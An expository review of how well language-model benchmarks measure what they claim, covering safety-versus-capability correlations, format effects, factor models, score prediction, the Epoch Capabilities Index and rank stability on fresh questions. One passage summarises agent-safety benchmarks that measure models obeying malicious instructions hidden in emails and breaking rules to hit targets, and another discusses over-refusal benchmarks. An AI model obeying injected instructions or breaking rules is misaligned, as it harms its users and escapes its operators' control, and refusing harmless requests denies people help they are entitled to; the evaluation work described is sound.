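Capability benchmarks agree with one another, but the average ρ was 0.29 lower within the safety groups, and it was often zero or negative for benchmarks of bias, refusal and safety detection (recognising harmful text). Modelling separate abilities also improved predictions more within safety groups (by 0.032) than within capability groups (by 0.012). A word like "bias" may cover several things that needn't go together, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made.

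They report one clear success for discriminant validity. Refusal benchmarks reward models for refusing harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks reward them for answering harmless requests that sound harmful. The average ρ between the two groups was −0.42, and modeling them as separate abilities raised AUC by 0.062, more than for any other pairing.

But a single trait, caution, could produce this pattern, because more cautious models will do well on refusal and badly on over-refusal. The shared version of the Rasch model can't represent this, because it assumes that more ability always means more right answers. Desai and colleagues reversed the scoring of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks for this reason, but they don't mention doing so for over-refusal. Users still need both scores, because a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe on the refusal score alone.

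Some benchmarks seem to be in the wrong group. BBQ tests for social bias with questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues compared BBQ accuracy's average absolute correlation with reasoning benchmarks to its average with other bias benchmarks. The average was 0.15 higher for reasoning benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy ranks models more like a reasoning test than like a bias test. BBQ was the only bias benchmark of the 56 that they found in the release documents for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

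A second bias benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, was closer to knowledge tests than to other bias tests, by 0.14. The method doesn't relabel every benchmark, since OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, fitted its own group far better than reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. The test doesn't establish that BBQ measures reasoning specifically, because reasoning and knowledge weren't separable in these data, so BBQ may be tracking general ability.

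Benchmarks for agents show even less agreement. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on four such benchmarks. AgentHarm measures whether a model carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, such as an email. ODCV-Bench measures whether it breaks rules to reach a target. One model couldn't finish AgentHarm, and Kendall's W for the other 11 was 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94.

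Four unrelated rankings would give a W of 0.25 on average, so there is no sign of agreement here. The published scores actually give a W of 0.19 after the usual correction for ties, which doesn't change the conclusion. (InjecAgent probably explains the discrepancy, because ten of the 11 models tied on it at exactly zero, and breaking those ties arbitrarily would change W.)

The implications for validity are less clear. Only AgentDojo and InjecAgent are supposed to measure the same risk, so they provide the only test of convergence, and InjecAgent barely separated the models. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview resisted every attack on InjecAgent, but essentially every attack on AgentDojo succeeded against them. Li, Fung and colleagues regard the AgentDojo result as a real weakness and note that rankings agreed well across four of its simulated workplaces, with a τ-b of 0.76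 to 0.92. But an error in how they ran or scored AgentDojo would also be consistent across workplaces, so this agreement doesn't rule one out.

The other pairs of benchmarks measure different risks, so low agreement between them may be correct. On ODCV-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 broke rules least often, at 12%, and Grok 4.20 most often, at 67%. On AgentDojo, however, attacks succeeded least often against Grok 4.20. If keeping to rules under pressure (ODCV-Bench) and resisting hidden instructions (AgentDojo) are separate traits, no single safety ranking can represent both.

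### How much does the format matter?

Campbell and Fiske's remaining check is whether tests agree because they share a method. Several bias benchmarks report gender and race results separately, which allows a small version of Campbell and Fiske's grid. If gender bias is a single trait, gender scores from two benchmarks should agree more than gender and race scores from one benchmark. Desai and colleagues found the opposite. The average ρ was 0.72 higher between scores for different groups of people on the same benchmark than between scores for the same group on different benchmarks.

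For a broader test, they sorted the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks into three formats: multiple choice, free response checked against an answer key, and free response judged by another language model. They used a regression to predict the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. Sharing a format added 0.275 to the expected correlation, while sharing a concept added 0.138. When they distinguished only between judged and unjudged benchmarks, the format effect rose to 0.526 and the concept effect disappeared (−0.058).

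The larger figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the judged benchmarks in this comparison test refusal, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks use a judge. The regression therefore can't properly separate the effect of using a judge from the effect of testing refusal rather than capability. The exception, SGBench-mcq, tests refusal by multiple choice, and its model rankings were closer to those of other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those of other refusal benchmarks. This supports a format effect, but the evidence comes from only one benchmark.

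The choice of judge doesn't seem to explain the result. When Desai and colleagues rescored four benchmarks with a different judge model, the difference between the format and concept effects stayed the same. They couldn't repeat this check for benchmarks that come with their own specialised judge.

The evidence from bias benchmarks is more convincing because their formats vary while the trait they are supposed to measure stays the same. For the same reason, two multiple-choice mathematics benchmarks that agree closely provide less support for a claim about mathematical ability than a multiple-choice test and a proof test that agree somewhat less closely.

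### One general ability, or model size?

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a dominant general ability could explain why the capability groups didn't separate. In the bottom row of the invented mixtures, specific abilities exist but are too small to notice, and every correlation is between 0.70 and 0.75. The earlier finding that equal training increases the share of the first principal component is consistent with this explanation.

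Their proposed remedy is to remove from each benchmark the part that the first component predicts, then compare what remains. In the invented example, removing general ability entirely would leave a correlation between two tests of the same ability of 0.57 in the mixture with strong specific abilities, but only 0.17 in the mixture with strong general ability.

In real data, if most benchmarks in the set are multiple choice, the first component includes skill at multiple choice, and subtracting it removes that skill's effect too. The subtraction also pushes the remaining correlations downward. With only two benchmarks, the first component is their sum, and what remains of one is the negative of what remains of the other. A study would need many benchmarks in varied formats for the subtraction to work well.

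Psychologists usually approach this with a latent factor model. For one language model's scores, its equation is

x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of scores, f is a shorter list of unobserved abilities, called factors, and e is the error specific to each benchmark. L is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each factor affects each benchmark. Benchmarks that test the same ability should load heavily on the same factor, and other benchmarks should load on it much less. In an exploratory analysis, all the loadings are estimated from the data. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher sets some of them to zero in advance to test a theory about which benchmarks measure the same ability.

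Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) made the first attempt in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, with an exploratory factor analysis of 29 language models on HELM. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. BBQ loaded on the reasoning factor, which led Desai and colleagues to test it. But the factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on a fit index where researchers usually want at least 0.90, and 29 language models are very few for estimating three factors across 34 tasks.

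In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Based on a theory of human intelligence, they expected the tests to divide into four human-like abilities, including reasoning and mathematical knowledge. The scores didn't fit that division, so they settled on a general factor and a smaller one that combined specialist knowledge with reading and writing. The general factor explained about 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in human intelligence tests.

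Kearns suspected that this general factor was mostly model size. Nobody can read a person's ability off a specification sheet, but a language model has a known number of parameters, and larger models do better on most tasks. His "structured capabilities model" therefore adds a second equation:

f = w log n + u,

where n is the number of parameters, w is how much each ability rises with log n, and u is whatever size doesn't explain. He also replaced the straight-line relation between ability and score with a logistic curve, because scores can't go above 100% or, on average, below guessing.

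Kearns fitted several versions to 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult multiple-choice problems. In a linear version with no term for model size, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In the full version, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. One covered simple tasks such as counting objects, another sarcasm and everyday causes, and the last keeping track of changes over several steps. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the linear version was a proxy for model size.

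His own comparison doesn't really support that. A version with the logistic curve but without the size term gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve rather than the size term seems to have broken up the dominant factor. All three factors also rise with size in both versions, so they probably correlate with one another, and whatever they share could still be a general ability.

The factors did somewhat better at predicting results on new tasks, though not convincingly. Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. He then used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how those abilities relate to the left-out task, and predicted the scores of the top 20%.

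| Predictor | Average squared error on the top 20% of models |
|---|---|
| Factors from the structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Principal components, as in earlier work by Ruan and colleagues | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The errors are on the logistic model's transformed scale, not in percentage points. Both sets of ability estimates predicted clearly better than size alone, so the scores contain useful information that size doesn't. The factors had lower errors on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the gap between 1.156 and 1.473 was far from significant (p = 0.637).

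That test treated the two sets of errors as unrelated, although both methods predicted the same tasks. Comparing the errors task by task gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still not significant. Most of the gap comes from one task about working out when something happened, without which the averages would be 0.89 and 0.99. Every task is multiple choice and comes from the same collection, so success here wouldn't show that the factors carry over to other kinds of test.

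### Does training in mathematics help elsewhere?

All of these studies observe models that developers have already built. Developers usually improve many abilities at once by using more computation and better data, so these abilities would rise together even if they were separate. Training a model on one ability and measuring how the others change would help test whether they are separate.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 20 openly available models tuned for reasoning. Most did well in mathematics, but their gains did not carry over to other areas. Models tuned by reinforcement learning transferred more of their gains than models trained to imitate worked solutions.

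Those models also differed in size and training data, so Huan and colleagues trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems. They trained two copies to imitate correct solutions from a larger model, one using solutions generated with the larger model's long "thinking" mode on and the other using solutions generated with it off. They trained a third with reinforcement learning. They tested each copy on four mathematics benchmarks, four benchmarks of other reasoning (science, coding, planning and medicine) and four that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

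| Version | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| Imitation, thinking on | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Imitation, thinking off | 32.3% | 44.1% | 29.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

(Two of the published averages for other reasoning, 45.2% and 60.0%, don't match the individual scores, so the table uses averages of those scores instead.)

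The four versions rank in the same order on mathematics as on other reasoning tasks. On tasks that need little reasoning, three of the six pairs switch order, which gives a τ of 0 with the mathematics ranking. The version that imitated long solutions gained 22 points in mathematics and lost almost 25 on the tasks that need little reasoning, which shouldn't happen if one general ability were behind all the scores. A mathematics leaderboard that included such specialised models would be a poor guide to which one follows instructions best.

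The agreement between mathematics and other reasoning depends heavily on the planning benchmark ACPBench, where the base model scored 10.7% and the trained versions scored 65% to 69%. Without ACPBench, both imitation copies score within a point of the base model on other reasoning, and only reinforcement learning produced a clear gain.

ACPBench also distorts the "transferability index" that Huan and colleagues use to summarise their results, which is the average relative gain on other tasks divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. A low starting score inflates a relative gain, and a small improvement in mathematics inflates the ratio. The copy that imitated short solutions gained least in mathematics and got an index of 742% for other reasoning, by far the highest of the three.

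Answer format may also explain part of the losses. On HaluEval, where models judge whether an answer contains made-up information, the copy that imitated long solutions scored 2.3%. Guessing yes or no should score about 50%, so this model has probably stopped answering in the form the scoring program expects. It may still be able to tell a true answer from an invented one.

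## Can scores on a few benchmarks predict the rest or be merged into one ranking?

If scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, a developer could run a few benchmarks and estimate the scores on the others, or combine them all into a single number. Current methods can usually predict a missing score to within about five percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but not to tell which of two leading models would score higher.

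### Filling a gap in a table of scores

Take four invented models, one of which nobody has tested on coding.

| Model | Science | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| Q | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| R | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| S | 60 | 62 | ? |

Every score in the table can be calculated from two numbers per model, a general level and a lean towards mathematics. The science score is the level, the mathematics score is the level plus the lean, and the coding score is the level minus the lean. P has a level of 70 and a lean of 10. S's two known scores give it a level of 60 and a lean of 2, so its coding score should be 58.

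Mathematicians say that such a table has rank 2, which has nothing to do with places on a leaderboard. In general, a rank-2 table follows the formula

score of model m on benchmark b = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂,

where the two u's belong to the model and the two v's are the benchmark's weights. In a rank-1 table with positive weights, every benchmark would put the models in the same order. Q can beat P on coding only because of the second number.

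With real scores, nobody knows the weights in advance. Matrix completion estimates them from the filled cells, much as a film service guesses how someone would rate a film they haven't seen. One common method, alternating least squares, works like this:

1. Start with random weights for each benchmark.
2. For each model, find the two numbers that best reproduce its known scores.
3. Hold those numbers fixed and find the weights that best reproduce each benchmark's known scores.
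4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predictions settle, then use the formula to fill the empty cells.

A penalty on large values stops the method from reading too much into a model with only a few scores.

### BenchPress

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 cells, or 23.3%, had a score. Developers and independent testers produced these scores under different conditions. (The paper puts the share from a model's own developer at about half in one place and about four fifths in another.)

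BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method, first converts each percentage s to log(s / (100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100. It then standardises the scores on each benchmark, gives every model and benchmark an average level, and uses alternating least squares to fit two factors to what remains. They write that two numbers largely determine a model's scores, but BenchPress uses three per model, since it has an average level as well as the two factors.

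They give two reasons for choosing rank 2. When they hid some scores and predicted them with a related method, the error was lowest at rank 2. In blocks of the table with no missing scores, two factors explained 91% to 98% of the variation. The second reason is weaker than it sounds because those blocks are small. One has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways. Two factors would explain more than half of the variation even in a block of random numbers that size.

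When half of each model's known scores were hidden, BenchPress predicted them from the remaining scores in the table with a median absolute error of 4.6 points. Using each benchmark's average score as the prediction for every model gave an error of about 10 points, and adjusting that average for the model's overall strength reduced the error to about 8. On an August 2026 version of the table, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, BenchPress's error was 4.4 points.

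Some of that error comes from variation in the scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that rerunning a benchmark can change a score by one to three points, and that switching to another testing program can change it by more than five.

Given the scores of five similar models with all the names hidden, GPT-5.5 did about as well as BenchPress, with an error of 4.7 points. With the names visible, its error fell to 3.5. It may have remembered some published results, so the lower error doesn't show how well it would predict a score that nobody has measured.

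Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the five benchmarks that best predicted scores on the rest. They found that GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces ratings, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 did so with a median error of 3.9 points. A set of five that is cheaper to run, including MATH-500 and AIME 2026, had a median error of 4.5 points. Both figures somewhat understate the error, because the benchmarks were chosen and tested on the same table of scores, and the five known scores were counted as predictions with no error.

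### Which benchmarks are hardest to predict?

BenchPress predicted scores less accurately on benchmarks where models' scores varied widely, where few models had scores, and where no other benchmark's results were closely correlated. Removing every other benchmark in the same category made no detectable difference to its accuracy. Predicting a mathematics score, for instance, doesn't seem to require other mathematics benchmarks, which fits the earlier finding that benchmark labels don't separate abilities well.

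Zeng and Papailiopoulos also looked for the single benchmark that best predicted each of the others. A suite of safety tests was the hardest to predict this way; its highest correlation with any other benchmark was 0.62. MRCR v1, which tests finding information in long texts, was next at 0.68, followed by HealthBench, OmniDocBench 1.5 and ComplexFuncBench. Two mathematics benchmarks, Beyond AIME and BRUMO 2025, were among the easiest and had a correlation of 0.99 with each other.

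A weak correlation doesn't always mean a large error. HealthBench counts as hard and MathVista as easy, but their typical errors were almost the same, at 2.8 and 2.6 points. The typical error on ComplexFuncBench was 11.4 points.

Some of the high correlations could also be due to chance. The median benchmark's strongest correlation with another benchmark was 0.97, but some pairs of benchmarks shared only five models. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks will have a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative, about 7% of the time, so the strongest of several dozen correlations would often reach 0.85 by chance. For example, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a correlation of 0.99 between GDPval, which tests professional work, and WideSearch, which tests search agents, but they warn against drawing any conclusion from it.

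### Do the predictions put models in the right order?

To test rank order, Zeng and Papailiopoulos replaced the scores they had hidden on each benchmark's leaderboard with predictions and kept the real scores elsewhere. They then checked the order of every pair of models in which at least one score was predicted.

| True gap between the two models | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Any gap | 83.8% |
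| At least 1 point | 86.3% |
| At least 2 points | 88.0% |
| At least 5 points | 92.1% |

The first row is equivalent to a τ of 0.68. But 77% of the pairs were at least five points apart, which makes them easier to order. Subtracting the last row from the first suggests that BenchPress ordered only about 56% of the closer pairs correctly, which isn't far above chance. This estimate is rough because the published percentages are medians across benchmarks.

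A separate calculation gives a similar answer. If prediction errors are normally distributed, a median error of 4.6 points means a standard deviation of 6.8. Suppose the leading model's score is known and its closest rival would actually score two points lower. A predicted score for the rival would put the two in the right order about 62% of the time, or 58% if both scores were predictions with independent errors. The odds may be a little better for top models, since BenchPress predicts strong models more accurately than weak ones.

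BenchPress can also attach a range to each prediction. The ranges had to be 27 points wide on average to contain the true score 90% of the time. The method's reliability ratings did help identify safer predictions, with a median error of 1.8 points for the fifth of cells rated most reliable.

The completed leaderboards recovered 72% of the models in the true top tenth, which is about two models on a leaderboard of average size. That is not very good for making a shortlist, given that about half the scores on each leaderboard were real.

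### Models unlike the ones in the table

Matrix completion learns how scores vary together across the models in its data, and a model trained in a new way may not follow that pattern. For example, the copy of Qwen3-14B improved at mathematics but got much worse at tasks that need little reasoning, and scores from few other models would have helped the method predict that.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that predictions became worse when they removed a model's closest peers from the table. Predictions for the newest third of models were also worse when the method had learned from the oldest third than from the middle third. They relate the first result to a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that predictions are reliable only for models that perform similarly to those used for fitting. This is a serious limit because developers have the most to gain from prediction when a model is new and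 different.

The most realistic test of BenchPress covered 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each one, BenchPress used only earlier models' scores and a few of the new model's own to predict the rest. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

The last figure is misleading because the known scores again counted as errors of zero. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores in the table. With ten of them known, the median of the 21 errors is the smallest of the 11 actual prediction errors, published as 0.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 79 scores, so the zeros lowered its median much less, and its figure is 5.7 points.

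Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, trained a neural network, MatrixFormer, on more than a million artificial tables with missing cells. It can then fill in a real table without further training. They tested it on four tables of benchmark scores, holding out a tenth of the models at a time, revealing up to 15 scores for each and predicting the rest. They compared it with kernel ridge regression, which predicts from the correlations between benchmarks. Errors are root mean squares, in units of each benchmark's standard deviation across models.

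| Table | Models × benchmarks | Cells filled | MatrixFormer | Kernel ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 5,452 × 57 | 100% | 0.290 | 0.271 |
| MTEB (text-embedding models) | 263 × 56 | 77% | 0.405 | 0.401 |
| Merged from nine collections | 118 × 114 | 31% | 0.608 | 0.717 |
| BenchPress data, February 2026 | 83 × 49 | 34% | 0.907 | 1.179 |

MatrixFormer did better on the two sparse tables, but the methods performed similarly on the full ones. The last row uses an early version of the BenchPress scores, not the BenchPress method, so these results don't show which of the two new methods is better.

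The results in that row also look worse than a median error of 4.6 points suggests. Kernel ridge barely beat predicting each benchmark's average. MatrixFormer cut the squared error by about 40%, but its typical error was still 0.9 standard deviations. Squaring gives heavy weight to the largest errors, which a median ignores. Many of the held-out models also lacked scores on the chosen benchmarks, so the methods often had fewer than 15 scores to work with.

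### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Instead of predicting missing scores, Epoch AI merges the available ones into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI. The paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), describes the approach as similar in spirit to item response theory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current equation:

expected score = logistic(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the two-parameter model again, with whole benchmarks in place of items. A model with C equal to D should score 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty sharply but does little to distinguish models far above or below it.

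Models that took several benchmarks connect the old ones with the new. Suppose two invented benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1:

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| F | 50% | not run |
| G | 90% | 20% |
| H | not run | 50% |

The equation puts G 22 points above the old benchmark's difficulty, based on its 90% score, and 14 points below the new one's, based on its 20%. The new benchmark is therefore 36 points harder. F is level with the old benchmark and H with the new one, so H is 36 points more capable than F, although they have no test in common. If G had scored 30% on the new benchmark, the gap would be 30 points. When few models have taken both benchmarks, one odd score can therefore shift the estimate for every model that took only the new one.

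The real index links 59 benchmarks, from GSM8K to FrontierMath, and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI rescales scores so that guessing counts as zero, corrects for known shares of faulty items, and keeps each model's best result across settings. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and estimates every other model's position relative to those two anchors. It publishes a 90% interval for each estimate, but the anchors have no interval. Epoch AI gives o3 a value of 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5, and the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro a value of 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. The overlap doesn't settle whether o3 is ahead, because the two estimates may share some of their error. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI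 methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents direct comparison between models as one advantage of the current method. With such a method, one can count how often o3 scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro across the plausible sets of values.

The equation never reaches 100%, so Epoch AI records a perfect score as 99.9%. The capability estimate depends on this choice. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to only 46 points above. Tim H raised this problem in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (November 2026). It matters most for the strongest models, which have the most scores near 100%.

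That month, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* a record value of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Earlier leaders were closer together. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead amounts to roughly seven weeks of progress.

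Lee also compared versions of the index for single subjects. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimate only the models' capabilities. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. The general ranking would have misled someone choosing a model for programming.

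### Averages, factors and the index

A plain average of the available scores would put G first at 55% and tie F with H at 50%, whereas the ECI order is H, G, F. The average penalises H for skipping the easy benchmark. Standardising each benchmark first doesn't fully solve this, because a strong model gets an ordinary standardised score on a benchmark that only other strong models have taken.

If every model were tested on every benchmark, the choice would matter less, just as the choice between accuracy and estimated ability matters less when every model answers the full set of items. But the index would still give more weight to benchmarks with steep slopes and little noise.

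A third option is to rank models by their score on the main factor that the benchmarks share. In the BenchPress data, all 133 benchmarks pointed the same way on this factor, and its ranking of models had a ρ of 0.89 with the ranking by average standardised score. That corresponds to the same order for about 86% of pairs, which leaves a fair number of models changing places because of the formula alone. (Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculated the factor after filling the table, so more than three quarters of the cells behind it were predictions.)

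The second factor separated coding and long texts from competition mathematics and web search, a difference that a single index cannot show. Zeng and Papailiopoulos add that part of this factor may come from training models more on some of these tasks than others. The factors could help with prediction whether or not they are real abilities.

### Diversity against stability

People who merge benchmarks usually want them to be diverse, so that the ranking covers more than one skill. They also want two models to keep their order when neither has changed. Zhang and Hardt argued in 2024 that these aims conflict. They treated benchmarks as voters and models as candidates, and drew on a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s.

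Arrow showed that no rule for turning voters' rankings of three or more candidates into one overall ranking can always meet all three of these conditions. If every voter prefers A to B, the result must put A above B. The order of A and B must depend only on how the voters order those two. No single voter may dictate the result. An average of ranks meets the first and third conditions, so it must break the second. The example below uses three invented models on three benchmarks, plus a near-copy of the weakest model.

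| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 50 |
| B | 75 | 66 | 58 |
| C | 40 | 35 | 54 |
| D (near-copy of C) | 38 | 33 | 52 |

Model A beats model B on the first two of three benchmarks and loses to it on the third. Model C is far behind both on the first two, but on the third it ranks between B and A, which moves A down a place.

| Rule | A and B only | With C | With C and D |
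|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank (lower is better) | A 1.33, B 1.67 | A 1.67, B 1.67 | A 2.00, B 1.67 |
| Average standardised score | A 0.33, B −0.33 | A 0.15, B 0.79 | A 0.35, B 1.09 |
| Average score | A 66.7, B 66.3 | unchanged | unchanged |

Under rank averaging, adding C removes A's lead, and adding its near-copy as well puts B ahead, even though neither A nor B has changed. The average win rate that Perlitz and colleagues recommend for a combined reference behaves the same way, because it is the average rank on another scale. With standardised scores, adding C alone is enough to put B ahead, because C widens the spread on the first two benchmarks and so makes A's leads there count for less.

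With a plain average, adding a new model doesn't change the order of the others. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because the average uses scores and not only ranks. But the order can depend on the units used for each benchmark. If benchmark 1 were reported out of 50 instead of 100, A's average would be 53.3 and B's 53.8, so the order would again change even though the models stayed the same.

If model A beat model B on all three benchmarks, adding another model or changing the units could not put B ahead under any of these rules. Such changes can reverse the order only when the benchmarks disagree, and Zhang and Hardt call this disagreement diversity. When they measured diversity and stability in existing collections of benchmarks, the more diverse collections had less stable rankings. This tendency in the data doesn't follow from Arrow's theorem, so saying that a collection "cannot be both"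 diverse and stable overstates it. A diverse collection can still order two particular models reliably if one of them is better at nearly everything.

ECI values can also change when new models are added, because each one helps determine the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes. Epoch AI warns that a model's value may shift slightly even if its own scores stay the same. Lee gave Claude Fable 5.1 a value of 164, two points below GPT-6 Astra. In *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, level with Gemini 4 Argon.

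## Does a ranking hold on new questions and in use?

When researchers replace a benchmark's questions with new ones of the same kind, scores often fall by several points, but the order of models changes little if the models span a wide range of ability. The order is less dependable among closely matched models and among models that developers have tuned on public questions. Few people have measured how well rankings predict usefulness in real work, so this is much less clear.

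Earlier sections covered predicting single held-out answers and filling in missing scores on existing benchmarks. Most of the tests below use questions written or kept secret to check a public ranking.

### New images for an old test

The best-known check of this kind comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that programs sort into categories, and by 2019 researchers had been tuning their programs against the same test images for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the original procedure. They collected photos uploaded to Flickr in a similar period, gave paid workers the original labelling instructions, and kept 10,000 images. They built a 2,000-image test set for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark, in the same way.

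Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models hardly changed. These are five of the more than 65 ImageNet models:

| Model | Old images | New images | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
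| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

PNASNet lost first place on the new images, but only to models it practically tied with. Of the 28 possible pairs among the eight ImageNet models in the main results, 27 stayed in the same order. Most of those pairs are easy to rank because the models cover a decade of progress.

Patel and colleagues incorrectly cite this result as showing that ranks fall when the data change modestly. In the original study, scores fell but the order was "almost exactly preserved".

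Recht and colleagues considered three reasons for the lower scores. Chance in the choice of images could shift scores by only about one point either way, too little to explain the drop. A second possibility was that researchers had fitted their models to the old test images. If so, later models, which had been through more tuning, should have improved less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point on the old images came with about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images. The remaining possibility was that the new images were slightly harder.

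To test this, they built two more sets from the same pool of photographs, favouring pictures that more of the workers had recognised. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the main new set than on the original, 3.2 lower on the second and 2.1 higher on the third. All three sets had correct labels, and in each the models' new scores followed a straight line when plotted against their old ones. A detail of how people pick images can therefore move scores by about 14 points while barely changing the models' ranking.

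They also give a simple model that would explain the pattern. Suppose each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − difficulty), averaging over the images gives

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Harder images raise μ, which lowers every score but can't change the ranking, because the models differ only in their skill, s. With σ = 1, models with skills of 1.5 and 1.0 score 86% and 76% when μ is 0, and 76% and 64% when μ is 0.5. The weaker model loses more points, so the gap widens, as it did in the real data.

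The published CIFAR-10 scores fit this well. The best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the weakest one listed fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Applying the inverse of Φ converts these scores to the scale of skill, where both models dropped by 0.45.

Recht and colleagues offer the model as one possible explanation. They also point out that overfitting could still have lowered every score by a similar amount, which wouldn't change the ranking. The explanation depends on the assumption that models differ in only one skill. That assumption fails if one model has seen the old questions and another hasn't, and new questions can then change the order.

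### A matched twin for GSM8K

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did the equivalent for GSM8K. They had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new word problems, without help from any language model:

1. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new one of the same length. The requested lengths followed GSM8K's own distribution.
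2. Reviewers checked the problems, and other people solved them without seeing the answers. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 survived this stage, and 1,375 passed a final quality audit.
3. The researchers discarded another 170 so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because models find big numbers harder.

They then checked whether the new problems matched GSM8K's. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 new ones. The third check was weaker. Two models presumed too old to have trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both sets, but one of them, GPT-2 XL, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either, so its score had almost no room to drop on the new set.

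Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop among 63 models, falling 8 points from 43.7% to 35.7%. Models from the Phi and Mistral families dropped fairly consistently, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets. Gemini 1.5 Flash gained almost 4 points.

Zhang and colleagues analysed scores rather than rankings, but their full results also show how the models rank. Across all 63 models, ρ is 0.99, and only 45 of the 1,953 pairs change order. Among the 28 models above 70% on GSM8K, ρ is 0.95, and 31 of 378 pairs (8%) change order. Pairs within this group make up less than a fifth of all pairs but more than two thirds of those that change order.

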